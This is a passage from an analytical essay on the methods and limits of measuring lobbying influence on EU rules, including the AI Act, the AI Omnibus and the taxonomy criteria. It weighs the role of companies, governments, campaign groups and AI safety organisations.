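Legislators have good reasons to meet the companies that a law will regulate. Officials deciding how to estimate training computation need to know how developers measure it, and developers hold most of that information. A high share of meetings with industry may therefore reflect the law's technical content as well as companies' political power.

Lobbyists also tend to meet people who already agree with them. A January 2026 analysis by the Observatory and LobbyControl found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had increased their meetings with far-right groups in Parliament. Bram Vranken, one of the researchers, attributed this largely to those groups' existing support for deregulation, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. If he is right, the meetings may have changed few opinions.

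A company may also lobby harder because it is losing. Its spending would then rise just before a defeat, and a simple comparison of budgets and outcomes would make lobbying look useless or even harmful, even though the company might have lost by more without it.

A lack of recorded access also does not prove that a group had no influence. A government may soften a rule because it expects a company to move investment abroad, even if the company never asks for a meeting. Access through a public consultation, meanwhile, can achieve little. The largest campaign about the first green list called for stricter criteria, but the final forestry and bioenergy rules moved towards the requests of two far smaller industry campaigns.

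### Comparing requests with adopted texts

One way to test for influence is to compare the wording a lobbyist requested with the wording of the law. The evidence is strongest if the phrase is unusual, the lobbyist proposed it before any official did, and it appears in the next draft. A match on a common phrase such as "reduce administrative burden" is almost no evidence, because governments, companies and the Commission have all used it for years.

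Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025, which included the AI Omnibus, with the positions of technology companies and their lobby groups. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that, of the eight major changes it examined, seven closely matched what the industry wanted. The eight include changes to data protection and electronic privacy law as well as to the AI Act.

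This is good evidence that the proposal pleased large technology companies. To show that the companies caused it, the researchers would need to count the requests that the Commission refused, because seven successes out of 40 requests would suggest much less influence than seven out of eight. They would also need to check who else had made the successful requests, since national governments and small European firms had asked for simpler rules too.

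The study also covers an early stage of the reform. Parliament and the Council added the changes to Annex I and safety components later, so comparing the Commission's proposal with companies' positions cannot explain them.

The Corporate Europe Observatory reported in February 2023 that, while the Commission was drafting the Act, large technology companies had lobbied to let providers assess their own high-risk systems and had exerted influence through an expert group dominated by industry. The Act does allow self-assessment for most Annex III systems, but EU product law had long given many manufacturers the same option, so the Commission might have chosen it without any lobbying.

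### Tracing documents and measuring distances

Researchers can also follow a request through emails, minutes and successive drafts. If a company sends an official a new definition, the official forwards it to colleagues with a recommendation, and the wording then appears in the next draft, that is far better evidence of influence than a meeting alone. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on internal documents as well as data on meetings, but documents that show what a company asked for do not always show why officials agreed.

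The method depends on complete records. *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, a study by Silva, Vranken and Bank of workshops on another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, described participants who seemed to have hidden their links to large companies. The researchers later added a correction because the Commission had given them documents that omitted most participants' affiliations. Many of those participants had disclosed their affiliations. The researchers maintained their conclusions, but the mistake shows how a gap in official files can look like concealment by a lobbyist.

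A third method places each party's position on a scale and measures how close the final law is to it. In an invented example where 0 means no new duties and 10 means very strict ones, the first draft of the law scores 8 and the final version scores 5.

| Party | Preferred score | Distance from the draft | Distance from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that lobbied | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Government that wanted lighter rules | 4 | 4 | 1 |
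| Company that did nothing | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The law moved three points closer to all three positions, so researchers cannot tell from the change alone who caused it. The company that did nothing got exactly what it wanted, and would look like the most successful lobbyist if researchers measured only how close the final law was to each position. Comparing many disputes reduces the role of luck, but the results still depend on how researchers score each position.

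Findings about influence can also depend on which earlier position the final rules are compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that negotiators "severely watered down" most binding obligations for general-purpose AI in December 2023. The final rules were lighter for many developers than Parliament's position, but much stricter than the voluntary codes that France, Germany and Italy had proposed.

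Newspapers, campaigners and legal scholars often cite the Observatory's counts, as Verfassungsblog does. This repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because articles that repeat a figure add no independent evidence for it. To confirm the counts, another team, preferably one with no position on the law, would have to collect the records independently.

### Did governments matter more than firms?

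Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) calls the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to rules for foundation models "the result of Big Tech’s intense lobbying". It cites visits by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft and the lobbying office that Mistral opened that summer. The rival explanation is that these governments wanted to protect their own industries and would have resisted strict rules even without the lobbying.

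Both explanations could be true. Mistral had an obvious interest in lighter rules, and France had an obvious interest in Mistral. To separate them, researchers would need to know what French officials thought before the company approached them. The disputes in which businesses and governments disagreed are more informative than those in which they wanted the same thing:

| Dispute | What businesses wanted | What governments wanted | Result |
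|---|---|---|---|
| Forestry criteria, 2021 | A looser carbon test and less paperwork | Several wanted looser rules | Looser in several respects |
| Insurance in Annex III, 2021–2024 | No entry for insurance | The Council added one | Life and health insurance on the list |
| Foundation models, 2023 | Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted rules for applications | France, Germany and Italy took much the same view | Binding duties for models |
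| Product laws in Annex I, 2026 | DIGITALEUROPE wanted relief for medical devices as well as machinery | Germany wanted to move machinery, and most governments opposed moving every sector | Only machinery moved |

On insurance and product laws, the result was closer to what governments wanted. This supports the view that even a well-funded industry needs governments' help to change a list. The result does not prove this, because the Council is one of the two legislators and its position will always affect the text. Companies may have had their most important successes earlier, by persuading national ministries.

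It is hard to show whether Siemens influenced Germany's position on machinery. Chancellor Friedrich Merz may have adopted the company's argument against "double regulation", or both may have responded to the same problem for German manufacturers. Influence is even harder to show for nuclear power, because the French state owned most of EDF, which operates the country's reactors. It makes little sense to ask whether the demand came from the government or the firm.

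Governments do not always get what they want either. France and Germany wanted a higher computing threshold but have not obtained it, perhaps because others opposed it or because the Commission is cautious or slow.

### Campaign groups and AI safety organisations

Groups that criticise corporate lobbying also lobby. BirdLife and WWF used their seats on the Platform to press for stricter taxonomy criteria, then used their resignations to draw attention to the dispute. The 118 organisations that opposed self-assessment under Article 6 in 2023 wanted to change a legal text, just as the insurers did. A fair study would measure the success of these groups the same way it measures that of companies.

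Digital rights groups pressed the Commission to set up the advisory forum sooner. The signatories of Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* include Amnesty International, BEUC, ECNL and the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. ECNL later joined the forum, and Lázaro Cabrera became one of its co-chairs. The Commission created the forum only a few weeks after their campaign, but the law already required it to, so the letter may have made little difference.

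AI safety organisations, which concentrate on severe risks from advanced models, also try to influence how the Act works. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, publishes the annotated copy of the Act. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the procedures the AI Office will follow when it enforces the rules for AI systems.

An expert can also be an advocate. Yoshua Bengio, who supported revising the computing threshold in 2025, now sits on the scientific panel. This does not break the panel's rules, which guard against financial and other interests but allow experts to hold opinions on policy. Still, a company that disagrees with him can fairly point out that panel members may have views about where the threshold should be.

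Campaign groups usually have less money than large companies and no product to sell, but they may gain donations, members or influence from a dispute. Officials need to check the evidence for both sides' factual claims, including companies' claims about compliance costs, because neither a public-interest aim nor a commercial interest determines whether a claim is true.

### The Ombudsman and the simplification laws

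The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals it considered urgent, including the Omnibus I Directive on sustainability reporting. She found that the Commission had departed from its own rules on evidence and consultation without adequately justifying the urgency.

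Her findings do not bind the Commission or invalidate the directive. They concern the procedure, not whether companies dictated the result. But a rushed procedure can favour organisations with staff in Brussels, because they can respond within days, before smaller groups learn that a proposal exists.

The finding did not cover the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed about a week earlier, also without a new impact assessment. Recital 2 of the final law cites "consultations of stakeholders" as a reason for the changes but does not identify which stakeholders asked for which amendment. Anyone studying who influenced the new boundaries must therefore reconstruct the requests from position papers, meeting records and leaked drafts.
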